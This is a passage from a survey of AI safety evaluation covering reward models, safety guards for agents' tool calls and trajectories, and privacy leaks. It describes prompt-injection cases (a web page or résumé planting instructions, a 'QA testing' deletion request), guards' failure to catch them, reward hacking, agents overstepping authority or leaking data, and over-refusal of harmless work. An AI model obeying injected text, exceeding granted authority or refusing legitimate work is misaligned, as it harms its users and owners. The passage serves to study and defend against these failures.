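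| Subset | Pairs | Better reply | Skywork-8B | RAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 136 | refusal | 77.2 | 91.2 |
| Refusals, dangerous | 100 | refusal | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Refusals, offensive | 100 | refusal | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | refusal | 95.5 | 97.4 |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | answer | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| All, weighted by size | 740 | | 92.7 | 95.1 |

A model that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. To score higher, it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that use alarming words, but it never has to compare two harmful replies or find the harm in a reply that looks helpful. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still miss the harm in the dosage reply from the start of this section. The benchmark also doesn't account for which harms were in a model's training data.

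Newer benchmarks test other things. The safety items in *RMGAP* (2026), which use XSTest prompts and similar ones from FalseReject, test whether a reward model can match replies of different styles to prompts that call for them. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much confidence a reward model loses when prompts contain typos or irrelevant details, or when replies change format.

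### Adding rules to the reward

One way to fill a gap is to write the missing rule and put it straight into the reward. OpenAI's method, published in 2024, starts from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and adds a second part made from written statements about the reply:

1. Researchers write yes/no statements such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply judges the user".
2. They write rules that rank combinations of these. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, which ranks above a reply with the forbidden content.
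3. A language model, the grader, reads each reply and estimates the probability φ that each statement is true.
4. The total reward is R + Σ wᵢφᵢ, where R is the helpfulness score and the w's are weights fitted so that the total follows the rankings.

The method has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. It needed 518 human-labeled replies, all for tuning the grader's prompts. It gave the best balance in tests with human evaluators.

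| Training | Replies without forbidden content, % | Harmless requests not refused, % | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The last column, which Mu and colleagues call an F1 score, combines two success rates and differs from the F1 score used for guard models. The chatbot trained with the rules scores higher on it because it answers more harmless requests. The chatbot trained with human safety data was still safer, both in this table and on unsafe prompts from real users, where 99.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 96.0% for the one trained with the rules.

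A developer who learns of a new harm can add statements and refit the weights without relabeling a large dataset. However, the experiments covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and didn't test adding a fifth area. The method also depends on a moderation model to find unsafe prompts for training, so a harm that model can't detect would hardly appear among them, even with a rule against it. The method also needs an accurate grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

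### Choosing five rules out of a hundred

OpenAI's researchers wrote rules for each kind of response they wanted. RAMO instead starts with a large pool and picks the rules that matter for each pair of replies. GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, and Li and colleagues kept the 100 that overlapped least. A rule counts as important for a pair if the two replies score very differently on it. For replies A and B to prompt x, the method picks the five rules with the largest values of

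|ψᵢ(A) − ψᵢ(B)| + γ × sim(x, i),

where ψᵢ is a rating from 0 to 1 on rule i, sim measures how close the rule's text is to the prompt, and γ sets how much that closeness counts. If two replies about medication score 0.9 and 0.2 on a rule about health warnings, and both score 1.0 on a rule about hate speech, the first rule has a difference of 0.7 and the second has none. The hate speech rule would only dilute the comparison.

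Rating every reply on 100 rules takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small model to predict which five to use. A larger model then rates both replies on those five rules, and the reply with the higher average is labeled as preferred. RAMO is Skywork-8B fine-tuned on only 1,000 pairs labeled this way.

RAMO's gain on RewardBench comes mostly from Do Not Answer, where it gets about 19 more pairs right out of 136. It also gets about eight more harmless requests wrong. Rule selection seems to matter, since RAMO scored 95.1 overall, compared with 93.9 for training on all 100 rules and 93.3 for five random rules. Training small Llama chatbots with RAMO modestly raised their average on a safety quiz, from 54.2 to 56.8 for the 1B model and from 76.7 to 77.4 for the 3B model.

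A pool of 100 rules should miss fewer harms than a list of 14 categories. A harm that none of the rules mentions can still go unpenalized, because both replies could get equal ratings on every rule and the label would then depend on rating noise. The trained reward model doesn't take the rules as input, so adding a rule means relabeling pairs and training again, although 1,000 pairs is not much work.

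### A reward model that reads the policy

CSRM, the reward model built by Jiang and colleagues, takes the written policy as part of its input, so a developer can add a harm by editing the policy. Its training data also avoids the misleading "safe" label. For each conversation, a language model invents two new categories: p⁺, which the reply violates, and p⁻, which is relevant but permits the reply. The researchers randomly drop categories from the original policy and sometimes insert p⁺, p⁻ or both. The label is "unsafe" if the reply violates any category in the resulting policy, and "safe" otherwise.

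In an invented example, a travel tip that recommends a wine bar is safe under an ordinary harm policy but unsafe under one that also bans promoting alcohol. "Safe" here means only that the reply breaks none of the rules in the prompt, so the model no longer learns from the label that a reply is harmless in general. The data contains about 260,000 examples of this kind.

Reinforcement learning also benefits from a graded score, so the researchers created pairs of policies that differ in strictness. For a category such as violence, a language model listed finer types of violation, sorted them by severity, and wrote guidelines that forbid the worst few and allow the rest. Generated guidelines don't always work as intended, so the researchers kept a pair only if a classifier nearly always flagged a reply under the strict version when it had flagged it under the lenient one, with a lower confidence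 bound on that rate above 95%. Even a pair with no exceptions needs at least 59 replies flagged under the lenient version to pass.

CSRM's score for a reply is r = log(P(safe)/P(unsafe)), and the same reply should score higher under the lenient policy. The training loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_lenient − r_strict − m),

where the margin m sets how far apart the two scores have to be. The formula printed in the paper has the two scores the other way round, which would train the opposite order. This is probably a slip, since the finished model's average score for violent replies is −1.38 when the policy forbids them and 3.62 when it allows them. The main model uses m = 0. In tests on a smaller model, larger margins hurt, which makes sense because the filter establishes that one guideline is stricter but not by how much.

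The table gives accuracy at picking the safer of two options, where guessing would score 50%. The options are a strict and a lenient policy for the same reply in the first two columns, and two replies in the third.

| Model | BeaverTails, two policies | WildGuardMix, two policies | Safe RLHF, two replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.1 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 64.0 | 58.0 | 59.0 |
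| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| CSRM | 78.2 | 64.8 | 76.3 |
| CSRM without invented categories | 76.2 | 65.7 | 76.6 |
| CSRM without either addition | 58.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the strictness pairs. The invented categories add almost nothing here, though they matter a good deal for classifying replies under unfamiliar policies. The test pairs come from the same process as the training pairs, and Jiang and colleagues say the results don't show generalization to other kinds of pairs. Even so, 65% on WildGuardMix is not very good for a task so close to the training data.

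### Training chatbots on held-out policies

The more important test is whether CSRM can train a chatbot for a policy that was not in CSRM's own training data. Jiang and colleagues started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which has little safety training, and used the held-out CoSApien policies. Their text mentions four policies, but the results cover five. For each policy, they generated 2,000 extra prompts, removed near-duplicates and sampled 1,024 for training. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a separate helpfulness score. The table shows the chatbot's safety, helpfulness and combined score after online reinforcement learning with each of three models as the source of the safety score.

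| Policy | Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.62 / 4.46 / 2.76 | 0.92 / 3.80 / 3.48 | 0.77 / 4.75 / 3.60 |
| Film production | 0.78 / 4.28 / 3.39 | 0.87 / 3.49 / 3.11 | 0.81 / 4.93 / 3.98 |
| Game development | 0.71 / 4.48 / 3.13 | 0.87 / 3.59 / 3.10 | 0.80 / 4.72 / 3.71 |
| Language learning | 0.71 / 4.48 / 3.13 | 0.93 / 3.04 / 2.83 | 0.83 / 4.71 / 3.88 |
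| Public prosecutor | 0.84 / 4.53 / 3.84 | 0.94 / 4.12 / 3.90 | 0.85 / 4.89 / 4.17 |

(Llama Guard 3 has identical figures for game development and language learning, which may be a copying error.)

CSRM has the highest combined score under all five policies, but the chatbot trained with the general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is safer under all five. Average safety is 0.81 with CSRM and 0.90 with the general model. If these are shares of compliant replies, CSRM's chatbot breaks the policy nearly twice as often. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower helpfulness of the general model's chatbot to excessive refusal, which is plausible given how readily the general model labels things unsafe.

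Which chatbot is better depends on how bad a violation is. The combined scores are close to safety multiplied by helpfulness, so a violation seems to count as zero, the same as a useless reply. If compliant and violating replies are equally helpful, subtracting the helpfulness of violating replies instead would give averages of roughly 2.97 for CSRM and 2.92 for the general model. A prosecutor's office might accept more violations in exchange for more helpful replies, while a publisher that bans certain content might not.

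The trade-off was much smaller with an offline method, in which the chatbot learns from a fixed set of its own replies ranked by the reward. With this method, CSRM's safety score was within half a point of the general model's under three policies and at least 3 points higher under the other two. Its combined scores were again the highest.

Jiang and colleagues didn't study reward hacking, where a chatbot learns to get high scores without doing what the developer wants, but they acknowledge that replies could get around a rule's wording while still giving users what the rule was meant to prevent. Lee and colleagues' results with Jev make this worth testing. So does the finding that CSRM still flagged most violations after the testers deleted the relevant rule, which means its scores depend on more than the policy text. A reward model that follows instructions can also follow bad ones. *Bayesian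 Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that learns what to prefer from examples in its prompt, and reports that reversed safety examples made it prefer harmful behavior.

### Searching for the gaps

Written rules and policies only help once someone knows which harm is missing. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to find missing harms by attacking the reward model and the chatbot together. A language model called the Safety Mentor writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one, a forensics expert asks how to make a convincing fake video for a courtroom demonstration. The Mentor also writes a harmful reply and a safe one.

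The chatbot then answers the request, and a separate judge scores the answer for harm. The reward model scores the Mentor's two replies. This gives three kinds of failure:

- **Type A:** the reward model scores the harmful reply highly, but the chatbot answers safely.
- **Type B:** the chatbot answers harmfully, but the reward model gives harmful content a low score.
- **Type C:** both fail, so nothing in training would correct the chatbot.

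Ingredients that lead to failures, and others of the same type, become more likely in later requests. After collecting 4,000 failures, the researchers fine-tune the reward model on types A and C, then train the chatbot against the repaired reward model on types B and C. They also mix in ordinary helpfulness data and examples that discourage refusing harmless requests.

The repair raised the safety score of Skywork-RM-Qwen3-4B, a public reward model, from 93.2 to 97.6 on RewardBench. As with RAMO, most of the gain was on Do Not Answer (78.7 to 94.8), and accuracy on harmless requests fell slightly (95.2 to 93.4). The chatbot, Qwen3-1.7B, gave fully safe replies to 95% of HarmBench requests, up from 75%, but wrongly refused 10% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7%. The same two-stage procedure with 10,800 general safety pairs reached 88% on HarmBench.

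Repairing the reward model seems to improve safety beyond what training the chatbot alone achieves. When the researchers trained only the chatbot, on 3,000 ARES prompts, it scored 86% for safety on HarmBench. When they repaired both the reward model and the chatbot, using 2,000 examples, the chatbot scored 91%. This is some of the better evidence that gaps in a reward model limit the safety of the chatbot trained against it.

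In a second round of attacks on the repaired system, 4.3% of attempts found a failure, down from 63.5%. Both rounds presumably used the same taxonomy, so the drop is weak evidence about harms outside it. Liang and colleagues note this limit and add that their method doesn't cover tool use or longer conversations. The taxonomy has six broad groups of topics, including some that many lists lack, such as automated market manipulation.

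Later in its pipeline, ARES applies a narrower filter, keeping only the requests that ShieldGemma judges harmful. Google reported results for that guard on just four types of harm. If ShieldGemma doesn't flag requests for a particular harm, they never reach the repair data, however inaccurately the reward model scores the replies.

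## Judging the actions of agents

Most of the judges described so far evaluate a chatbot's text. An AI agent also takes actions, and a tool call can do serious damage without containing a harmful word. The table shows four invented histories that could lead an agent to call `delete_folder("client_archive")`.

| What happened before the call | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to delete the client archive. | allow |
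| The user asked for more disk space, and the agent picked this folder. | stop and ask the user |
| A web page that the agent was reading told it to delete the folder. | block |
| The user asked for the deletion, but company rules say that client records must stay for seven years. | block |

The command is the same in every row, so a judge that sees only the command can't tell the cases apart. It also needs the user's request, a record of what the agent has read and done, and the operator's rules. The web page case is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read.

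Some guards judge each tool call just before it runs, which gives them a chance to prevent harm. Others read a whole trajectory and label it unsafe if any step was unsafe. These can spot a problem that builds up over several steps, but often only after the harm has happened.

### Content guards on single tool calls

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, tested existing content guards on single calls, without retraining them. Each item in their benchmark, TS-Bench, contains the user's request, the agent's steps so far, the descriptions of the available tools and the next call. The label is safe, controversial or unsafe, and the main results count controversial calls as unsafe. The test calls fall into three subsets, which the researchers made by running agents on three existing safety benchmarks:

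- AgentHarm (731 calls) has users who ask for something harmful, plus harmless requests for comparison. There is no outside attacker.
- ASB, or Agent Security Bench (5,237 calls), has attackers who inject instructions. About half of the attack tools are openly malicious, judging by their names and descriptions.
- AgentDojo (1,220 calls) also has injected instructions, but the attacker makes the agent misuse ordinary tools, such as one that sends email.

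Each cell of the next table gives the percentage of unsafe calls that the model caught, followed by the percentage of safe calls that it wrongly flagged. The second percentage is not in the paper but follows from the reported accuracy and recall and the size of each class.

| Model | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81 / 18 | 15 / 8 | 22 / 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85 / 31 | 8 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
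| GPT-4o (general) | 96 / 78 | 60 / 29 | 100 / 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 90 / 88 | 84 / 78 | 99 / 78 |
| TS-Guard (trained on tool calls) | 97 / 46 | 94 / 4 | 89 / 7 |

Llama Guard 3 does well only on AgentHarm, where the harm is already in the user's request. A guard can catch those calls from the request alone, and Llama Guard 3 seems to do roughly that. It flagged a calculated 85% of the clearly unsafe calls and 79% of the controversial ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

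On the other subsets, the user's request is usually harmless, and Llama Guard 3 missed about 2,100 of 2,500 unsafe calls on ASB and 275 of 352 on AgentDojo. Its accuracy on AgentDojo was 75%, compared with the 71% that a guard would score by never flagging anything.

The general models have the opposite problem. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call on AgentDojo but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues conclude that an injected instruction anywhere in the history is enough to make many models flag whatever the agent does next, including calls that only continue the user's task. If an operator blocked calls based on those verdicts, an attacker could shut down the agent just by planting a suspicious sentence.

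### Content guards on whole trajectories

Whole trajectories are harder still for content guards to judge. *AgentDoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) presents a guard built to judge them and a harm taxonomy that classifies every unsafe trajectory by where the risk came from (8 categories, such as a malicious user or a corrupted tool output), how the agent failed (14) and what harm followed (10). The laboratory's benchmark, ATBench, uses the same taxonomy. An early version has 500 trajectories, and a later one, described in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), has 1,000. About half of the trajectories in each version are unsafe.

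| Model | 500 cases: recall | Precision | 1,000 cases: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.8 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 16.4 | 100.0 | 30.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (AgentDoG's base model) | 52.8 | 64.1 | 15.3 | 77.6 |
| AgentDoG, 4B | 95.6 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 97.6 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 65.6 |

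Llama Guard 3 caught 17 of the 250 unsafe trajectories in the early version and about 19 of the 497 in the later one. Qwen3Guard caught 2 of those 497.

*AgentDoG* attributes this mainly to training data, since these guards were trained on single prompts and short conversations, not on long records full of tool calls. Another likely cause is that content guards judge the last turn of a conversation, which in an unsafe trajectory is often a cheerful message that the task is complete, sent several steps after the harm. A guard could therefore fail this test even if it could tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation matters more. Llama Guard 3 did better on shorter records. Its recall was 46% on R-Judge and 25% on ASSE-Safety, two older benchmarks whose trajectories average about 500 tokens, compared with about 4,000 tokens in the later ATBench.

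The format of the question also matters a great deal. When Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, gave Llama Guard 3 a web agent's trajectory and a policy, its accuracy was 42%, the same as the share of items that were violations, so it must have flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing on the same items. Neither result is much evidence of what these models count as harmful, because they seem to have defaulted to one answer when the input was unfamiliar.

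### Guards trained on agents' actions

The obvious remedy is to train guards on agents' actions. TS-Guard, in the first table of results, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with reinforcement learning on tool calls. For each call, it judges whether the user's request was harmful, whether the call follows an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. The reward is one point for three correct answers, minus a third of a point for each mistake.

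TS-Guard was trained on calls from three of ASB's ten domains and from AgentAlign, a separate dataset of harmful and harmless requests. It caught 89% of the unsafe calls in AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, with few false alarms. This is good evidence that it can handle a new environment, although the kind of attack was familiar because ASB also consists of prompt injections. TS-Guard rated many of the unsafe calls only "controversial", however. If only "unsafe" ratings count as catches, its recall on AgentDojo drops to 53% and its F1 falls below GPT-4o's.

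How a system responds to a guard's flag also affects how many tasks the agent completes. Mou and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo with no guard, and the attackers' tasks succeeded 56% of the time while the agent completed 27% of its users' tasks. Stopping the agent whenever TS-Guard flagged a step cut the attackers' success to 1%, but also cut completed tasks to 21%. Sending TS-Guard's reasons back to the agent, so that it could choose another step, kept the attackers' success at 1% and raised completed tasks to 43%.

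AgentDoG shows how much a guard's score can depend on the test. It was trained on synthetic trajectories and reached 93% accuracy on the early ATBench, which came from the same generating process but used none of the same tools. New tools alone were therefore not a problem. On the later version, its accuracy was 64%. Its recall held up, but it wrongly flagged about 61% of the safe trajectories, up from 10%.

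The later set has longer trajectories, some with delayed triggers that are planted early and take effect several turns later. It also pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so a guard can't judge a trajectory by its suspicious setting alone. GPT-5.2 also dropped, from 90% to 69%, but it had an advantage on the early set because it had helped label it. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 on the later set, 76.7, and AgentDoG scored 71.1. A guard that flagged all 1,000 trajectories would have an F1 of 66.4.

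### Holding out a website

Wen and colleagues' benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, includes the closest thing to a held-out-category test for agents. It contains about 60,000 pairs of a policy and a web agent's trajectory, from five kinds of site. GPT-4o drafted the short, checkable policies, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". The researchers labeled a sample by hand, then a language model labeled the rest in the same way, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

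They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter general model on these pairs to make their own guard, PolicyGuard-4B. For the leave-one-domain-out test, they held out each kind of site in turn and trained on the other four.

| Site left out | F1 on the four training sites | F1 on the site left out |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 0.927 | 0.912 |
| Map | 0.934 | 0.908 |
| Reddit | 0.934 | 0.906 |
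| Shopping | 0.937 | 0.914 |
| Shopping administration | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Average | 0.932 | 0.909 |

The guard scores only about 2 points lower on a site absent from its training data. The experiment is more thorough than LEG's, which removed four topics at once, because it holds out each domain in turn and uses the in-domain score as a baseline.

But the test holds out only the website, and the kinds of rule stay much the same. A guard that learned on GitLab a rule about confirming before deleting can apply it in a shop's back office. The same language models wrote and labeled the policies for all five sites. When people relabeled 287 pairs, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time. The guard's accuracy on its training sites averaged 93.3%, higher than that agreement rate, which suggests that it partly learned the labeling model's habits, and those don't change with the website.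 The test shows that the guard transfers well to new websites with familiar rules, which is useful to an operator adding a site, but it is weak evidence about how the guard would handle a new kind of rule.

### Off their home benchmarks

*UniGuard* includes a stricter test, which runs each guard on benchmarks that other people built. The table gives F1 scores from that test, along with the score a guard would get by flagging everything. For DynaBench, this baseline assumes that half of the conversations break a rule.

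| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | agent trajectories | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | web agents and policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | chatbots and policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | many formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B with policy examples | many formats and policies | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
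| Flagging everything (calculated) | | 66 | 60 | 67 |

AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard each score best of the five guards on their own benchmark. On the other benchmarks, they mostly do about as well as a guard that flags everything, or worse. PolicyGuard-4B performs steadily across websites but fails almost completely on ATBench, whose trajectories come without a policy to check them against.

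UniGuard is an attempt to fix this by training one guard on many formats. Its developers took 1,000 cases from ordinary safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, an agent's trajectory and a record of several agents working together. Part of the training objective makes the model's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats. The small content guard they started with scored only 9.8 on ATBench and 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench, and the training made it usable. Its scores on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed.

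UniGuard's F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is what a guard would get by flagging every trajectory. UniGuard may not be flagging everything, since other mixtures of hits and misses can give the same F1, but the score alone isn't evidence of skill. ATBench's format was also newer to UniGuard than the harms were. The agent trajectories in UniGuard's training data cover 14 ways an agent can fail, which match ATBench's 14 failure modes one for one under slightly different names (such as "over-trusting tool results" for "failure to validate tool outputs").

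Adding examples made from PolicyGuardBench's training policies raised the score on that benchmark but hardly changed the scores on the other two. The researchers attributed the gain to the added policies coming from the same domain as the test policies.

### The argument from missing authority

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that more training of this sort can't solve the problem, because the information that decides the case isn't there to learn from. Their argument runs as follows:

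1. Harm in a text is a function of the text. Bomb-making instructions are as dangerous whoever asked for them, so a model can learn to recognize them from labeled examples.
2. Harm in an action depends on the authority the action uses, auth(a), and on the authority the user granted, A. The action goes too far when auth(a) is not contained in A. It also depends on whether the instruction came from the user or from an attacker.
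3. Neither A nor the source of the instruction appears in the output. The string that deletes user 7731 is the same whether or not anyone approved it.
4. So a model that learns from labeled inputs and outputs can only pick up surface features that happen to go with danger, such as alarming words.
5. Enforcement therefore has to sit outside the model, in a mechanical check that holds the record of what the user granted and compares each call with it.

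In one test, an injected text asked an agent to demonstrate the account-deletion feature "as part of QA testing" by removing a user. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist prompt injection carried out attacks like this one 78% of the time, apparently because they contained none of the words it had learned to associate with attacks. The study that reported this result also found that models with such training failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model.

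They also describe a problem that can arise without an attacker. Narrow tools tend to require more details than broad ones, such as which folder or account to use, so an agent that takes the easiest route ends up using more power than the task needs. The usual benchmarks don't detect this because they score only whether the model refused or complied, and they count a completed task as a success.

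Even when an agent's output doesn't show that an action is harmful, the text the judging model reads often does, particularly when that model is a guard. A guard that reads the trajectory can identify that the user asked for a summary of a web page and that the request to delete an account came from the page. TS-Guard's training includes this judgment, and its AgentDojo result suggests that a model can learn it well enough to apply it in an environment it wasn't trained on.

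Authority is a harder case because it is only partly visible. A request to delete last month's drafts grants permission to delete some files, but a rule that the finance folder is off limits may exist only in a company handbook. If the handbook isn't in the prompt, Li and Zhao are right, and training could help the guard only by luck. If it is, the guard has both auth(a) and A, and experiments can test whether it can compare them. Most of Li and Zhao's evidence is about the acting agent, and they don't test separate guards that receive the rules.

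### Guards that see the rules and the tools

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested guards under nearly the conditions that are missing according to the argument. Their guard receives the user's request, the proposed call, the written policy, the tool's description and whatever part of the environment's state is visible before the call runs, but not the effects the call would have.

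The policies belong to ten families, such as limits on amounts, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. Every violating call uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard can't succeed by learning which tools are forbidden. For example, a policy may allow a transfer tool, but only for amounts up to $500.

To make the cases, the researchers had one language model write requests meant to lead to a compliant or a violating call, and had another act on them as the agent. They ran the calls in a simulated environment that could be reset. The table gives two failure rates, in percent, on 535 violating and 535 compliant episodes.

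| System | Episodes in which a violation got through | Harmless episodes blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (Claude Sonnet 5), no policy | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| The same agent, policy in its prompt | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| PolicyGuard-4B as guard | 32.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, no training | 19.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, trained | 8.2 | 7.5 |

Without the policy, the agent nearly always carried out the request. This is partly because the requests were designed to elicit violations, but it also fits Li and Zhao's premise. An agent that doesn't know about the $500 limit has no reason to stop at $500. Putting the policy in the prompt removed most of the violations without any training, so those violations came from missing information. Training a separate guard reduced the remaining failures further, but the trained guard blocked about twice as many harmless episodes as the untrained one.

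In the same paper, Shang and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3-14B on PolicyGuardBench, where it missed 9.9% of violations. It missed only 0.4% on the pairs where the input contained enough information to tell whether there was a violation. They picked this subset after the fact, which may make the model look better than it is. Even so, most of its misses seem to come from cases that nobody could have judged from the text provided.

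The trained guard still let 8% of the attacks through, and for a rule like a spending limit, a few lines of code would make no such mistakes. Shang and colleagues didn't compare their guard with a complete set of coded checks, but they justify it by noting that many operators will have rules in ordinary language that nobody has turned into code. Mechanical checks also depend on how well authority is specified, and Li and Zhao list how to do this for open-ended tasks as an open problem. For most operators, it probably makes sense to use code for the rules that code can express and a guard model for the rest.

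The training helped by a similar amount on 67 scenarios that Shang and colleagues call out-of-domain, reducing the share of violations that got through from 17.1% to 7.9%. These scenarios come from groups that supplied no training data, but they use the same simulated environment and ten policy families as the training set. Shang and colleagues say their splits don't establish generalization to new policy types or deployments.

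Their attempts to extend this work gave mixed results. In a pilot with a different simulator, the share of violations that the guard missed fell from 20% to 2%, but the share of harmless cases it blocked rose by about 13 percentage points. On VIOLA, a benchmark of several agents working together, the trained guard missed 19% of violating trajectories, compared with 27% for the untrained guard, but it blocked 12 of the 18 harmless trajectories. Each VIOLA trajectory has about 15 steps to check, and a false alarm on any step blocks the whole trajectory, so a guard with a low error rate per call can still be useless over a long task.

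### Things the agent failed to do

An agent can also do harm by leaving something out. For example, an airline agent might rebook a passenger without telling them, or a hospital agent might not pass on an urgent test result. Guards that run before each tool call are poorly suited to catching these omissions, because a call that the agent never makes doesn't trigger them. Shang and colleagues' definition of a violation covers forbidden tools, unmet conditions and off-limits resources, all of which concern calls that the agent does make.

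Some omissions can be detected when the agent takes a later action. For example, one PolicyGuardBench rule requires the agent to confirm the user's intent before clicking on certain links, so a guard can detect the missing confirmation at the click. Other duties, like telling the passenger, have no later action that would reveal the omission. A guard could only catch those omissions by checking the finished trajectory against a list of what the agent owed to whom, and by then the passenger may have missed the flight.

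ATBench includes omissions. One of its failure modes covers steps that the agent skips or fails to take, and one of its harms, "Functional & Opportunity Harm", covers missed opportunities and work left undone. Li and colleagues asked models to name the harm in each unsafe trajectory. All four models in their breakdown by category, including GPT-5.4, named this one correctly less than 30% of the time. The figure is only a rough indication of how well models judge omissions, because a model can misname the harm and still notice that something was wrong, and the category also includes poor or incorrect work. UniGuard's training data has 152 unsafe agent trajectories for skipped or broken workflows, but its developers give no separate score for them.

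Refusing a legitimate request is itself an omission. Under Li and Zhao's definition, a safe action must accomplish what the user wanted, stay within the authority granted and be free of an attacker's control. By that standard, a guard that blocks a third of an agent's harmless work causes failures, and a benchmark that scores only unsafe calls will miss them.

### Harm to the agent's owner

Content taxonomies mostly concern what a text might do to its readers or help them do to others. An agent can also harm the person or company it works for, even when everything it writes is polite. *AgentDoG* describes a user who asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The user's contacts include a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer with that name. The agent reasons that people usually send money to coworkers, picks the coworker and reports success. In another case, a job applicant hides a sentence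 in a résumé saying that the application has already passed, and the employer's screening agent schedules the interview.

None of a content guard's usual categories covers the payment case, where an agent sends a small sum to the wrong friend. Agent-specific taxonomies do cover it, with categories such as acting without confirmation and financial harm. ATBench even counts a task done correctly but at needless expense as a failure. But these judgments depend on the owner's interests. One user would want the agent to ask which Zhang Wei to pay, while another who only ever pays one of them would be annoyed by the question. Because owners differ in this way, a written rule settles the matter better than a trained sense of harm could.

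Some of these harms appear only when an agent's actions are considered together. Wen and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose user has forbidden alcohol, wants no more than one cake and has a budget of $200. The agent completes an order that includes alcohol and several cakes and exceeds the budget. Only the alcohol is wrong by itself. A guard checking one item at a time would pass each cake and most of the other purchases, and whichever item happens to come last puts the order over budget. PolicyGuard-4B's errors are mostly missed violations, and Wen and colleagues found that many of them involve running totals. The violations in Shang and colleagues' tests all show up in a single call, so those tests don't cover this kind of harm.

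## Judging privacy leaks

Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails and AEGIS2.0 all have a privacy category, whose typical case is a request for someone's personal data, such as a home address. These categories don't clearly cover an assistant sharing information it is allowed to see with someone who isn't. This kind of leak becomes more likely once an assistant can read its user's email and files.

In an example from *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a community organizer asked an agent to email a foundation requesting a $12,500 grant and to look up the budget figures with a banking tool. GPT-5.5 wrote a polite email with the right figures, but added that the organization had $5,423.15 in its checking account. No attacker was involved, and nothing in the email looks harmful. *Capable but Careless* (2026) attributes such leaks to agents including more information than the task needs.

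### Contextual integrity

Most research on such leaks uses contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five things that describe a flow: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence or with consent). A flow is proper only if all five fit the norms.

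Suppose Maria's assistant can read her email, which includes a neurologist's letter, and it is about to send the sentence "Maria has epilepsy."

| Recipient | Why the assistant would send it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's new doctor | The doctor asked for her medical history before an appointment. | share |
| Maria's employer | The employer asked why she was away on Tuesday. | withhold |
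| Maria's employer | Maria asked the assistant to explain why she can't work on ladders. | share |

The subject, sender and information type are the same in every row. Sending the information to the employer instead of the doctor is improper unless Maria requests it. A guard that sees only the sentence can't judge all three cases correctly, just as it can't judge a deletion command without knowing who asked for it.

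Some systems simplify the norms into a table of who may know what. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) defines a function ψ(a, ρ) that is 1 if the assistant may disclose attribute a to a person in role ρ and 0 if not. For example, ψ(diagnosis, doctor) = 1 and ψ(diagnosis, employer) = 0. This handles the first two rows but not the last, because the role is the same and only the terms have changed. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) gives its judge more information, including the recipient's assigned task and the applicable norms.

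### Personal data and company secrets

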